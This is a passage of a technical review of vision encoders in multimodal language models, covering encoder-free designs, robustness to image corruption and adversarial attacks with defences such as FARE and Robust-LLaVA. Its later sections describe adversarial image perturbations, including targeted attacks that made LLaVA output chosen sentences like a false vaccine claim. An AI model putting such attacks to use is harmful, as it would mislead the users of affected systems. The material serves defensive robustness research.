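The visual information gain is the sum of two parts. The first is what the model gains from the patches as an unordered collection, including their colours and textures. The second is what it gains from their arrangement, which it needs for reading. The table shows the losses on document images for a small language model (323 million parameters), with and without a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder.

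| Image shown | No encoder | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 1.62 | 1.75 |
| Shuffled patches | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Real image | 1.52 | 0.92 |

Restoring the layout raised the average log-probability of the correct next token by 0.06 without the encoder and by 0.70 with it. The larger gain doubles the token's typical probability (e^0.70 ≈ 2). When the model had to read digits off a document, the real image also raised accuracy from 62.4% to 89.9% with the encoder, but by at most 3.4 points without it.

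The two designs had nearly equal losses on shuffled images for five of six image types, so Ge and colleagues conclude that the encoder's advantage comes from how it handles layout. That seems right for reading, but the shuffle may exaggerate how much layout matters. They shuffled the pixels before the encoder ran, and SigLIP 2 presumably never trained on such images. Its self-attention would mix each patch with the wrong neighbours, which could also degrade its features for the patch's own content.

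An encoder with the same architecture but random weights didn't help during the first eight billion tokens of training. The Meta study trained for much longer, with budgets equivalent to at least 56 billion tokens, which could explain why the two results appear to conflict. Pretraining the encoder may mainly help early in training.

Production models without a separate encoder seem to make up most of the difference. Ge and colleagues measured layout information in 19 public model versions, using the same documents for each. Gemma 4 12B, which has no separate encoder, scored 0.53 to 0.76, depending on version and settings. Recent models with encoders scored 0.65 to 0.82, while LLaVA-1.5, with its 336-pixel encoder, scored 0.19. A larger Gemma 4 model with an encoder still scored 0.20 higher than the 12B model when both used about 260 visual tokens.

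### The encoder inside the language model

If an encoder-free model can read a document, some part of it must be encoding the image. Chen and colleagues saw this ability develop during training. The loss of their encoder-free models fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. In a model with eight billion parameters, the share of layer 12's attention that went to visual tokens rose from 0.217 to 0.645 during the drop. They propose that, because the training loss is computed only on text, visual tokens improve only when text tokens attend to them, which does little to reduce the loss until the visual tokens are useful. After training, the early layers changed visual tokens much more than the same layers did in models with an encoder.

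Harwath and colleagues looked for the point where this internal encoding ends. They gave Gemma 4 12B the same photographs with no caption, the right caption or wrong captions, and compared the features at each layer using centred kernel alignment:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

Each row of X and Y holds one item's features, with the average subtracted, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The measure is 1 if both sets of features arrange the items in the same way. It stayed close to 1 up to layer 12 and then fell quickly, so the text before an image barely affects how the first 12 layers process it.

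Those layers can even run on each kind of input separately. On 1,142 questions that require both a picture and a sound recording, Harwath and colleagues processed the picture, the sound and the question in isolation and merged them at a chosen layer. Accuracy stayed near its normal 40% when they merged at layer 12 or earlier, but fell to 25%, the same as guessing, when they merged later.

In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) place the end of visual processing later. They trained linear probes to classify 31 kinds of object using the visual tokens at each layer of Gemma 4 12B. Accuracy was 8.4% before the first layer and peaked at 95.5% at layer 21. In Qwen3-VL, which has a separate encoder, it was already 94.2% at the start. Gemma's first layers also arranged images most like DINOv2's first layers, while Qwen3-VL's input best matched DINOv2's layer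 19.

They then added strong noise to the visual tokens at one layer at a time and asked the model whether the picture showed something alive. Noise at any layer up to 22 lowered accuracy to about 64.5%, the same as always giving one answer. With noise at layer 24 or later, accuracy was at least 95%, so the model had already moved the information it needed into other tokens. In Chameleon, a model that receives images as discrete codes, the same transition came at layers 8 to 11.

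The two results for Gemma 4 12B are compatible, because visual tokens can keep becoming more useful after they start to mix with text. Together they mean the internal encoder has no clear last layer, which matters when judging its quality. Harwath and colleagues tested the features at layer 10 on ten image tasks. These features averaged 58.4, against 73.6 for a small SigLIP 2 encoder and 70.1 for a small DINOv2. They matched both encoders on pathology images (72.7%) but scored 48.1% on traffic signs, against 80.8% for SigLIP 2. Layer 10 was the best of the first 12, but Ogata and Nakashima's probes kept improving until layer 21, so these scores may understate the quality of the features the model finally uses.

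### Nothing separate to certify

Visual features can therefore still limit a model that has no encoder. If its early layers lose the edge of a lesion, later layers can't restore it. A hospital can test a separate encoder on its own scans, freeze it, and replace it if a better one appears. But in Gemma 4 12B the same weights process images, sound and text, so retraining them to fix a visual error may also change how the model handles language. A certificate for "the encoder" in such a model would have to specify which layers it covers, and the experiments point to different layers.

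The practical loss is smaller than it sounds, because a good encoder never guaranteed good answers. The models that Fu and colleagues tested failed on tasks that their encoders could do alone. Engineers can still probe the internal layers, as these studies did, and may be able to extract them. Harwath and colleagues trained a copy of the first 12 layers to handle only sound, and it kept most of the original performance with about 7% of the parameters, but they did not try this for images.

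None of these experiments measured how much answers worsen when images are corrupted or adversarially perturbed, and none tested a model on a clinical or driving task. The closest tests were the probes on pathology images and traffic signs, which examined features rather than answers, and RealWorldQA, a general benchmark that includes photographs taken from vehicles. Chen and colleagues' encoder-free models were ahead on that benchmark at two of the six sizes with listed scores and behind at the other four. Ogata and Nakashima removed fine detail from 60 images and found that Gemma's early features changed more than its late ones, but they did not check whether its answers got worse.

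## What happens when the image is blurred, noisy or resized?

Almost all the results so far come from clean images. Cameras in cars, phones and clinics also produce blurred, dark and noisy images, and software often compresses or resizes an image before a model receives it. Researchers call this ordinary damage corruption, to distinguish it from deliberate changes by an attacker. Good results on corrupted images don't necessarily mean that a model has a good encoder. Most corruption tests measure the whole system, and a model can do well on them because it hardly uses the image.

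### How a corruption test works

To test the effect of image damage, researchers use a program to degrade every image in an existing benchmark and leave the questions and correct answers unchanged. They can adjust the strength of the damage, such as the radius of a blur, and repeat the test at several severity levels. Most of the recent tests borrow their types of damage from ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark for image classifiers. *BRUCE* (2026) applies the same method to scientific images, using blur, low contrast, cropping and rotation.

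The basic measure is the drop from the clean score:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupted}}$$

where A is accuracy. One of the broadest tests comes from Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*. On one of their two sets of questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% with clean images and lost 30.2 points under the most harmful corruption, which left it at 60.0%. Relative to the clean score, that is a loss of 30.2/90.2, or about 33%. The error rate rose from 9.8% to 40.0%, roughly fourfold, which is probably the figure that matters most to someone relying on the answers.

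Neither the absolute nor the relative drop allows for guessing. Without any image, the same model still scored 42.0%, so having the image was worth 48.2 points. Saxena and colleagues call this the visual gain and divide the drop by it:

$$\frac{\Delta}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{no image}}} = \frac{30.2}{48.2} \approx 63\%$$

At 100%, a damaged image would be no more useful than no image. The drop is also a net figure. Damage made right answers wrong on 32.4% of the questions, so it must have made wrong answers right on about 2%.

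### The most harmful kinds of damage

VLM-RobustBench has 49 types of image damage. Forty-two come in low, medium and high severity, and seven, such as flipping the image, are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly requires looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has harder, college-level questions. Their main results cover nine of the models, answering without written reasoning.

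Most mild damage did little harm. At low severity on MMBench, scores fell by at most one point in 304 of the 378 combinations of model and corruption. A few types of corruption caused the large drops. The table shows average drops on MMBench, in percentage points, for two families of models. Elastic warping stretches parts of the image unevenly, and shot noise imitates the grain of a dim photograph.

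| Damage | Qwen3-VL: low | Medium | High | InternVL3.5: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

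Enlarging images at the highest setting lowered every model's MMBench score by 26 to 34 points, more than any other corruption. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile", because resampling and geometric changes did far more harm than most changes to colour, brightness or compression. Resampling and geometric changes caused about two thirds of the drops above ten points on MMBench and all nine of those on MMMU-Pro.

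The pattern is real, but it does not extend to all geometric changes. Rotation by up to 30 degrees, shearing and changes of perspective are not among any model's five worst corruptions on MMBench. The result for enlargement is also hard to interpret, because enlarging a picture does not by itself remove anything from it, and the benchmark's parameter list gives only the factor, which is six at the highest setting. The model's software might then shrink the picture to fit a limit on visual tokens, which would cause some blurring, or the benchmark's software might crop it back to its original size, which would leave only one thirty-sixth of the scene and no way for any encoder to recover the rest.

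Some of the "errors" may be correct readings of the changed image. Flipping images left to right lowered scores by 6.9 points on average, but Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers. If a question asks which side the dog is on, a model that reads the flipped image correctly is marked wrong. The same problem affects questions about colour when the colours are inverted, a change that lowered scores by 10.1 points.

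Glass blur did the most harm at its lowest setting, which Saxena and colleagues cite as evidence that visible severity is a poor guide to difficulty. But glass blur normally scrambles neighbouring pixels and smooths the result, and the settings vary only the smoothing, so the higher ones may partly smooth the scrambling away. Across all corruptions on MMBench, the drop in accuracy did not rise steadily with severity in 30% of cases, though a difference of one question in 869 was enough for a case to be counted. An engineer should therefore test the damage a particular camera produces at several strengths, rather than assume that a model that passes a severe test will also pass milder ones.

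Larger models were not consistently more robust. Qwen3-VL lost more than a tenth of its MMBench score on clean images in 3.8% of settings at both 4 and 30 billion parameters, while InternVL3.5 with 4 billion parameters did so in 9.8%. The two families use different encoders, but they also differ in their language models, training data and image preparation, so these results don't isolate the effect of the encoder.

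### Why patches might make encoders fragile

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the fragility comes from the way Vision Transformers cut images into patches. Each number the encoder first computes for a patch is a weighted sum of its pixels. Take a patch of only four pixels with a striped pattern, 1, 0, 1, 0, and weights of 1, −1, 1, −1:

$$\text{original: } 1 - 0 + 1 - 0 = 2$$
$$\text{half as bright: } 0.5 - 0 + 0.5 - 0 = 1$$
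$$\text{shifted by one pixel: } 0 - 1 + 0 - 1 = -2$$

Dimming the striped patch weakens the signal without changing its sign, but moving the stripes by one pixel reverses the sign. When a patch has hundreds of pixels, random noise partly cancels out in the sum over its pixels. Elastic warping moves the contents of neighbouring patches by different amounts, so it could change many of these sums in ways that were rare in the encoder's training data.

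The argument is plausible but incomplete. Objects in ordinary photographs fall at every position relative to the grid, so the later layers must already learn to tolerate many shifts during training. Saxena and colleagues offered the idea as a hypothesis and did not measure the encoders' features. A direct test would apply the same warping and check whether a probe on the encoder fails along with the complete model.

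### Small models for small devices

Phones, robots and cars often need models that use little memory. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared two such models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters, stored at 16 bits each. Each model answered 2,000 questions about photographs from the VQAv2 benchmark and wrote 2,000 captions.

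On clean images, the smaller model answered 47.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.6% for the larger one. Erol used GPT-4o to sort 100 failures per model and task into types. Among the three main types on VQAv2, the smaller model more often named the right object but got an attribute wrong (69% of failures vs. 52%). The larger model more often gave an answer that suited the type of scene but not the picture itself (20% vs. 4%). In captions, the smaller model more often missed a prominent object (47% vs. 17%). GPT-4o was given only the text, so it could not check what the pictures contained.

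The most worrying difference between the models was in how they handled negation. After a model had correctly described something in an image, Erol asked it whether it was true that the thing was not shown. The correct answer is "no", which SmolVLM2 gave in 2% of trials on VQAv2 and none on captions, compared with 49% and 86% for Qwen. A driver-assistance system that made this error might agree that no obstacle is present when one is. Since SmolVLM2 had already recognized the content, the fault may lie in how it handles negative questions.

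Confidence did not follow accuracy. Qwen's average confidence was 0.999 on VQAv2, where it was right 55.6% of the time, and 0.998 on captions, where it was right 91.1% of the time under a lenient scoring rule. An operator could not have used Qwen's confidence to pick out doubtful answers. SmolVLM2 was overconfident on VQAv2 and underconfident on captions.

Erol measured confidence only on clean images. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues, 2026) also measured it on noisy ones. On the scale Zhang used for warning signals, where 0.5 is useless, the confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.684 on clean images and 0.588 under strong noise, so it became a worse guide as errors became more common.

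Erol's blur test is too small to compare the encoders. It used 100 images that both models had handled correctly, and each model then got 97 right. The 95% interval for each drop runs from zero to seven points. Erol also points out that the two models differ in size, numerical precision and architecture all at once, and adds two more versions of Qwen to separate these factors:

| Model | Clean (%) | Blurred (%) |
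|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M, 16-bit | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 16-bit | 81 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 16-bit | 97 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4-bit | 100 | 97 |

In the last two rows, both versions of the model scored 97% on the blurred images. Erol takes the compressed version's larger drop as a sign that compression makes a model more sensitive to blur, but that version started at 100% only because Erol had chosen images it got right. In the first two rows, SmolVLM2 lost slightly less accuracy than Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is some evidence that its encoder is not a special weakness, but the difference is a single image.

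### Locating the damage

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the same corruptions at several points in a model. They added four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and snow to photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard object-recognition dataset. They then trained linear probes to identify the main object from the encoder's features and from the connector's output, and asked the complete model a multiple-choice question about the object. The table shows accuracy on clean images and average accuracy across the seven corruptions.

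| Model | Encoder probe | Probe after connector | Complete model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 97.3 → 89.7 | 96.6 → 88.2 | 94.1 → 87.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 89.3 | 90.2 → 87.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 → 95.3 | 98.6 → 95.9 | 70.0 → 69.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 → 95.2 | 99.0 → 95.4 | 38.0 → 38.2 |

For LLaVA-NeXT, these results point to the encoder's features as a source of the loss. The probe lost 7.6 points using features that the connector and language model had not yet processed, and the model's answers lost 6.8. Under Gaussian noise alone, the probe lost 11.8 points and the answers lost 11.1. The connector added less than a point to the average loss in every model, which only weakly supports Chandhok and colleagues' view that the connector is the least robust part.

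The study does not test the patch hypothesis, because none of the seven corruptions warps or enlarges the image, but a separate experiment offers a hint. Cutting photographs into a four-by-four grid and shuffling the pieces lowered the score of LLaVA-NeXT's encoder probe by only 4.0 points, whereas reducing them to outlines lowered it by 15.5. Local texture seems to matter more than overall arrangement for naming objects. That could help explain why scrambling nearby pixels lowers performance, though not why heavy JPEG compression lowers it so little.

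On clean images, Chandhok and colleagues found the same kind of extraction bottleneck as the studies of matching and simple drawings. A probe on LLaVA-1.5's encoder identified dog breeds 91.9% of the time, but the complete model did so only 19.9% of the time. On the relative position of two objects, the probe scored 50.2% and the complete model 63.0%. They blame the encoder for losing spatial information, but the model's higher score shows that the features held more than the probe found, probably because the probe read only an average of the patch vectors.

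### Robustness from ignoring the image

BLIP-2's answers lost nothing to corruption, but that model was right only 38% of the time to begin with. Chandhok and colleagues note that answers can appear robust because visual information reaches them poorly. A simple model makes the point. Suppose a system uses the image on a share u of questions, with accuracy a, and guesses on the rest, with accuracy g. Then

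$$A = u\,a + (1-u)\,g, \qquad \Delta = u\,(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}).$$

A system that never uses the image (u = 0) loses no accuracy, however badly the encoder fails. If a is the encoder probe's accuracy and guessing scores 6.6%, BLIP-2's score on clean images implies that u is about 0.34, so its predicted drop is only about one point.

This explains only part of the pattern. For LLaVA-1.5, the same calculation gives a u of 0.93 and a predicted drop of 5.6 points, twice the observed 2.8. Perhaps noise made the probe fail mostly on difficult photographs that the complete model already got wrong. The language model also receives individual patch vectors, which may preserve information about an object that noise obscures in their average.

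VLM-RobustBench shows the effect in newer models. The next table covers Qwen3-VL on MMMU-Pro, where many questions can be partly answered without the picture. The last column shows the average share of the gain from seeing the picture that corruption removed.

| Parameters | Clean score (%) | Visual gain (points) | Share of gain lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 31.5 | 7.1 | −6.8 |
| 8 billion | 35.2 | 11.4 | 4.7 |
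| 30 billion | 40.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 |

The smallest model looks the most robust, and its average score rose slightly with damaged images, but it also gained the least from having an image. On MMBench, where having the image raised all three models' scores by about 48 points, the trend disappears. Damaged images reduced that gain by 3.9%, 5.2% and 3.5%.

Written reasoning can make a model look less robust for a similar reason. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro questions, almost 15 points more than the version that answers directly. Under the strongest enlargement, the Thinking version fell 23.1 points to 26.9%, while the direct version fell 8.9 points to 26.3%. The Thinking version was still no less accurate, but almost all of its advantage depended on a usable image.

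Some tests reward models for being insensitive to the image. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024) examines how consistent a model's outputs remain when its inputs are corrupted. A model that described every photograph as "a street" would be perfectly consistent. A corruption score is therefore hard to interpret without the model's scores on clean images and with no image.

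### Can the features be repaired?

If corruption merely shifted an encoder's features in a predictable way, software could shift them back. Piórczyński and colleagues tried this on three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using RealWorldQA and 15 corruptions at high severity. The corruptions lowered accuracy by 8 to 12 points on average. The correction rescales each number in a feature vector so that its average μ and its spread σ match those of clean images:

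$$T(x) = \mu_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{corrupted}}}\,(x - \mu_{\text{corrupted}})$$

The correction worked for a probe that sorted pictures into five kinds of scene, such as an open road or a night drive. Corruption cut the probe's accuracy from 94.5% to 57.6%, and the correction raised it to 84.0%, so much of the information that seemed lost was still recoverable but in an unfamiliar form. The same kind of correction, applied to the visual tokens at the same point in the model, recovered almost none of the language model's lost answers. The probe used one average per image, in which the differences between tokens cancel out, while the language model uses every token, and the damage differed from one token to the next.

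Another experiment replaced the features of a noisy image with those of its clean original in a growing share of patches. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion, and replacing about a third of the patches recovered half the loss. Replacing all of them necessarily restored the clean score, because the language model then received the same input as for the clean image. This confirms that the damage reaches the answer through the features, but a better encoder might not have prevented it, because strong noise can erase a detail from the picture itself. Testing people on the same damaged images would help to show whether the encoder missed a detail or the noise had erased it.

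Retraining the connector may be more practical than repairing the features. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, connected one DINOv3 encoder to four language models and trained a module to turn corrupted features back into clean ones. With the connectors unchanged, the module had mixed effects and often lowered scores. Retraining the connectors on the repaired features raised the score in 33 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Retraining them on the unrepaired features usually worked as well or better, and repairing the features first gave a higher score in only ten combinations.

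The gains were often small, and robustness explains only some of them. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about scenes, retraining raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 58.82 to 59.67, but retraining with clean images alone raised it to 59.35. The results also do not show whether cleaner features would help, because the repair module had not brought the features any closer to the clean ones when Zhu and colleagues checked it on a sample of GQA images.

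## Can an attacker mislead the encoder, and does hardening it help?

An attacker can do far more harm than noise or fog, with a far smaller change to the image, by calculating how to alter the pixels so that the model fails. Researchers call this change an adversarial perturbation and state its size as the most that any colour value may move. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so at 4/255 each can rise or fall by up to four steps. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible in *Robust CLIP*, but say a user who looked closely could notice 4/255.

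Such small changes matter because they can all push the encoder's output in the same direction. The encoder sums n = 588 weighted numbers for each patch. The effect of random noise on this sum grows roughly with √n, while the effect of coordinated changes grows with n. If the weights are similar in size, coordinated changes have about √588 ≈ 24 times the effect of random noise, and later layers can enlarge that effect further.

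### One encoder, many models

Many vision-language models use the same public encoder with its weights unchanged. A perturbation that shifts this encoder's features changes the input to all of those models, including ones the attacker has never had access to.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether images perturbed to mislead one model also mislead another that shares its encoder. They used LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, which share the CLIP encoder but have different connectors and language models. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches captions written by people and can exceed 100. LLaVA scored 115.5 on clean photographs and 25.5 on photographs perturbed to mislead OpenFlamingo. OpenFlamingo scored 79.7 on clean photographs and 8.3 on photographs perturbed to mislead LLaVA.

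In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) did the reverse, keeping the language model and changing the encoder. Perturbations of 4/255 computed against LLaVA with CLIP did not lower the score of a version with a hardened encoder, which scored 117.4 on the perturbed images and 117.3 on clean ones. Sharing a language model was therefore not enough for the attack to carry over. But perturbations computed against the hardened version, whose encoder was derived from CLIP, lowered the score of LLaVA with CLIP from 126.5 to 88.8.

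### Training on the worst nearby image

The standard defence is adversarial training, which shows the encoder perturbed images while it learns:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\phi,z)$$

Here φ is the encoder, x is a clean image and z is any image whose colour values all lie within ε of those in x. The inner step searches for the nearby image with the highest loss L. The outer step adjusts the encoder to reduce that loss, and the two steps alternate.

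The methods differ mainly in their choice of loss. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the class labels of ImageNet. It compares the image's features with captions such as "a photo of a goldfish" and trains the encoder to pick the right one even for the worst nearby image:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{e^{f_y(z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(z)}}$$

where f is the cosine similarity between the image's features and the caption for class k, and y is the correct class. Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems. The loss gives the encoder no reason to preserve distinctions outside ImageNet's classes. It also ignores the length of the feature vector, because cosine similarity depends only on direction, whereas LLaVA's connector receives features whose length matters.

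Their own method, FARE, uses no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder and trains the new one to reduce

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{original}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The new encoder is trained to keep its features for the worst nearby image close to the original encoder's features for the clean image. Because the nearby images include the clean image itself, a loss of zero would mean that the new encoder gives clean images exactly their old features. The connector and the language model would then receive the inputs they were trained on, so engineers can put the hardened encoder into a finished model without retraining anything else.

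In practice the loss does not reach zero, and the formula constrains only CLIP's summary vector, not the patch vectors that LLaVA uses. How well the swap works therefore has to be measured. Trying it takes little computation, because FARE needs only two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

### What hardening gains and costs

Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into the same LLaVA-1.5 model and computed new perturbations against each version, with full access to its weights. The table shows caption scores on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the percentage of correct answers on VQAv2. It also lists the perturbation size used to train each hardened encoder.

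| Encoder | Captions, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Questions, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

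With the original encoder, the model answered no questions correctly under the 4/255 attack. A model with no image would guess some of them correctly, so the attack pushes the model towards wrong answers rather than just hiding information.

Only the encoder differs between the rows, so it must account for the rise from 0.0% to 30.5%. This is stronger evidence of cause than a probe can give, because the experiment changes one component and measures the effect on the whole model's answers. Unstable features evidently caused much of the collapse, because the stronger FARE encoder recovered about half of the accuracy lost at 2/255 and two fifths of that lost at 4/255. The experiment does not show whether the remaining loss arises in the encoder or later in the model.

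The cost falls on ordinary images. With that encoder, the error rate on clean questions rose from 25.5% to 31.7%, or about a quarter more errors. If an attacker perturbs a share q of the images at 4/255, the hardened model is more accurate overall only when

$$(1-q)\times 68.3 + q\times 30.5 > (1-q)\times 74.5,$$

which requires q to exceed about 17%. Few operators would expect one image in six to be hostile.

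Average accuracy understates the danger because an attacker can choose which error the model makes. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six specific sentences, including a false claim about vaccines and a link to a website, using 25 images for each. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original encoder at both perturbation sizes. None succeeded against the encoders hardened at 4/255, although with 150 attempts the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%.

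The loss of accuracy on clean images also varies by encoder and dataset. When the encoders classified images without a language model, average accuracy over 13 datasets fell from 73.1% with CLIP to 61.1% with FARE and 54.2% with TeCoA, both hardened at 4/255. On satellite photographs, it fell from 62.6% with CLIP to 18.3% with FARE. Under attack at 4/255, the two hardened encoders were almost equal, at 32.4% and 31.9%, so FARE's advantage over TeCoA is mostly its higher accuracy on clean images.

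One dataset in that average gives a misleading impression of robustness. On PCAM, which asks whether a tissue sample contains tumour, FARE scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% at both perturbation sizes. Half the samples contain tumour, so giving the same answer every time would score about as well. The original CLIP was hardly better on clean images, at 52.0%, so neither encoder was useful for this task.

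Hardening also made LLaVA worse at recognizing which objects are present in ordinary photographs. Its POPE score fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA.

Later refinements to this kind of fine-tuning have made small differences. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a second loss that pulls the perturbed image towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong one. Compared with FARE trained on the same photographs, this raised the COCO caption score under attack at 4/255 from 45.2 to 48.1 and lowered the score on clean images from 107.8 to 105.3.

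### Hardening the encoder from the start

FARE and Sim-CLIP, a similar method, keep the new features close to CLIP's, which limits how far training can change them. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues removed this restriction by using two large encoders that had been trained on perturbed images throughout, first with web-scale collections of captioned images and then with ImageNet's labels. These encoders' features did not match CLIP's, so the researchers trained a new connector and fine-tuned the language model to use them.

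The next table gives their results for captions and for reading text in photographs. The scores come from samples of 500 images and are not directly comparable with those in the previous table.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Reading text, clean | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 126.5 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 117.3 | 54.5 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 33.4 | 9.7 |
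| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 50.6 | 34.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 8.9 |
| Robust-LLaVA, 632 million parameters | 108.4 | 88.7 | 73.6 | 43.9 | 25.1 | 15.9 |
| Robust-LLaVA, 1 billion parameters | 110.4 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 24.3 | 14.5 |

At 4/255, the larger Robust-LLaVA model scored more than twice as high as FARE on captions, but on clean images it lost almost half of the original model's ability to read text. The comparison with FARE also can't isolate the effect of any one change, because the new encoders were two to three times larger, were trained on far more perturbed images and were used with retrained later parts.

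*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, separates some of these factors. It adds encoders trained on perturbed images and their captions, without the final training stage on ImageNet's labels. One of these encoders is the same size as CLIP. The scores under attack below are for perturbations of up to 8/255.

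| Encoder | Captions, clean | Attacked | Reading text, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0 | 5.7 |
| Small encoder, ImageNet labels only | 77.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| Large encoder, captions then labels | 106.3 | 43.9 | 21.0 | 8.1 |
| Large encoder, captions only | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 17.8 |
| CLIP-sized encoder, captions only | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 16.4 |

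The CLIP-sized encoder almost matched CLIP on clean captions and lost four points on reading text, so size does not explain its robustness. Of the two large encoders, the one that skipped the label stage scored twice as high on reading text and was also more robust. Training on a fixed list of classes seems to have removed detail that the captions had preserved, which may explain much of Robust-LLaVA's loss in clean performance. Schlarmann and colleagues identified the same weakness in TeCoA.

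The trade-off between clean and attacked accuracy therefore depends heavily on the training method. On VQAv2, the CLIP-sized encoder lowered clean accuracy from 75.5% to 72.4% and raised attacked accuracy from zero to 37.6%. By the earlier calculation, it would improve overall accuracy once more than about 8% of images were attacked, even at this larger perturbation size. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) notes that adversarial training from scratch takes a lot of computation, but whoever trains an encoder this way can publish it for others to use.

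All these attacked scores depend on how hard the researchers searched for a perturbation. On captions at 8/255, FARE scored 48.6 against a single attack and 17.9 against a stronger combination of attacks. Better attacks could lower the other scores too, so those scores are upper limits on robustness.

### Can the rest of the model compensate?

A language model can repair some weak features, but in one test it did not learn to cope with perturbed ones. Malik, Naseer and Khan trained LLaVA's connector and language model on perturbed images while keeping the ordinary CLIP encoder frozen. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strongest attack was zero.

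The same training helped when the frozen encoder was already robust. Average question-answering accuracy under attack rose from 25.9% to 30.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. The later parts of the model could make better use of stable features but could not undo the damage to unstable ones. The failed run does not rule out that training an ordinary encoder together with the rest of the model could help. That would be closer to *Double Visual Defense* (2025), which uses adversarial training for both CLIP's pretraining and LLaVA's instruction tuning.

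Adding a hardened encoder alongside the ordinary one does little to protect the model either. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues combined their larger robust encoder with ordinary CLIP, each with its own connector. Against a weaker attack at 4/255, the robust encoder alone scored 93.2 on captions, CLIP alone scored 12.4, and the pair scored 18.1. On clean images, the pair scored 125.9, almost the same as CLIP alone.

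Training on clean images probably teaches the language model to rely on whichever encoder is more informative, here CLIP. An attacker would then need to change only CLIP's features, because the language model hasn't been trained to discount them when they are unreliable. Pairing the robust encoder with FARE gave 64.8, close to FARE's own 61.1, and pairing the two large robust encoders gave 94.4. Engineers who add an encoder to recover fine detail, as Tong and colleagues did with DINOv2, should therefore check whether it is easier to attack than the one they already had.

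Adding random noise to each image before the encoder processes it takes less compute than hardening. The noise disrupts the many coordinated changes that an attack depends on, but barely alters the features of clean images. In LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, Malik, Naseer and Khan found that noise raised the cosine similarity between attacked and clean features from 0.53 to 0.71, compared with about 0.95 in their best hardened model without noise. Scores on attacked images rose from near zero to levels comparable with those of hardened models. But they acknowledge that noise does not protect against an attacker who has full access and adapts to the defence.

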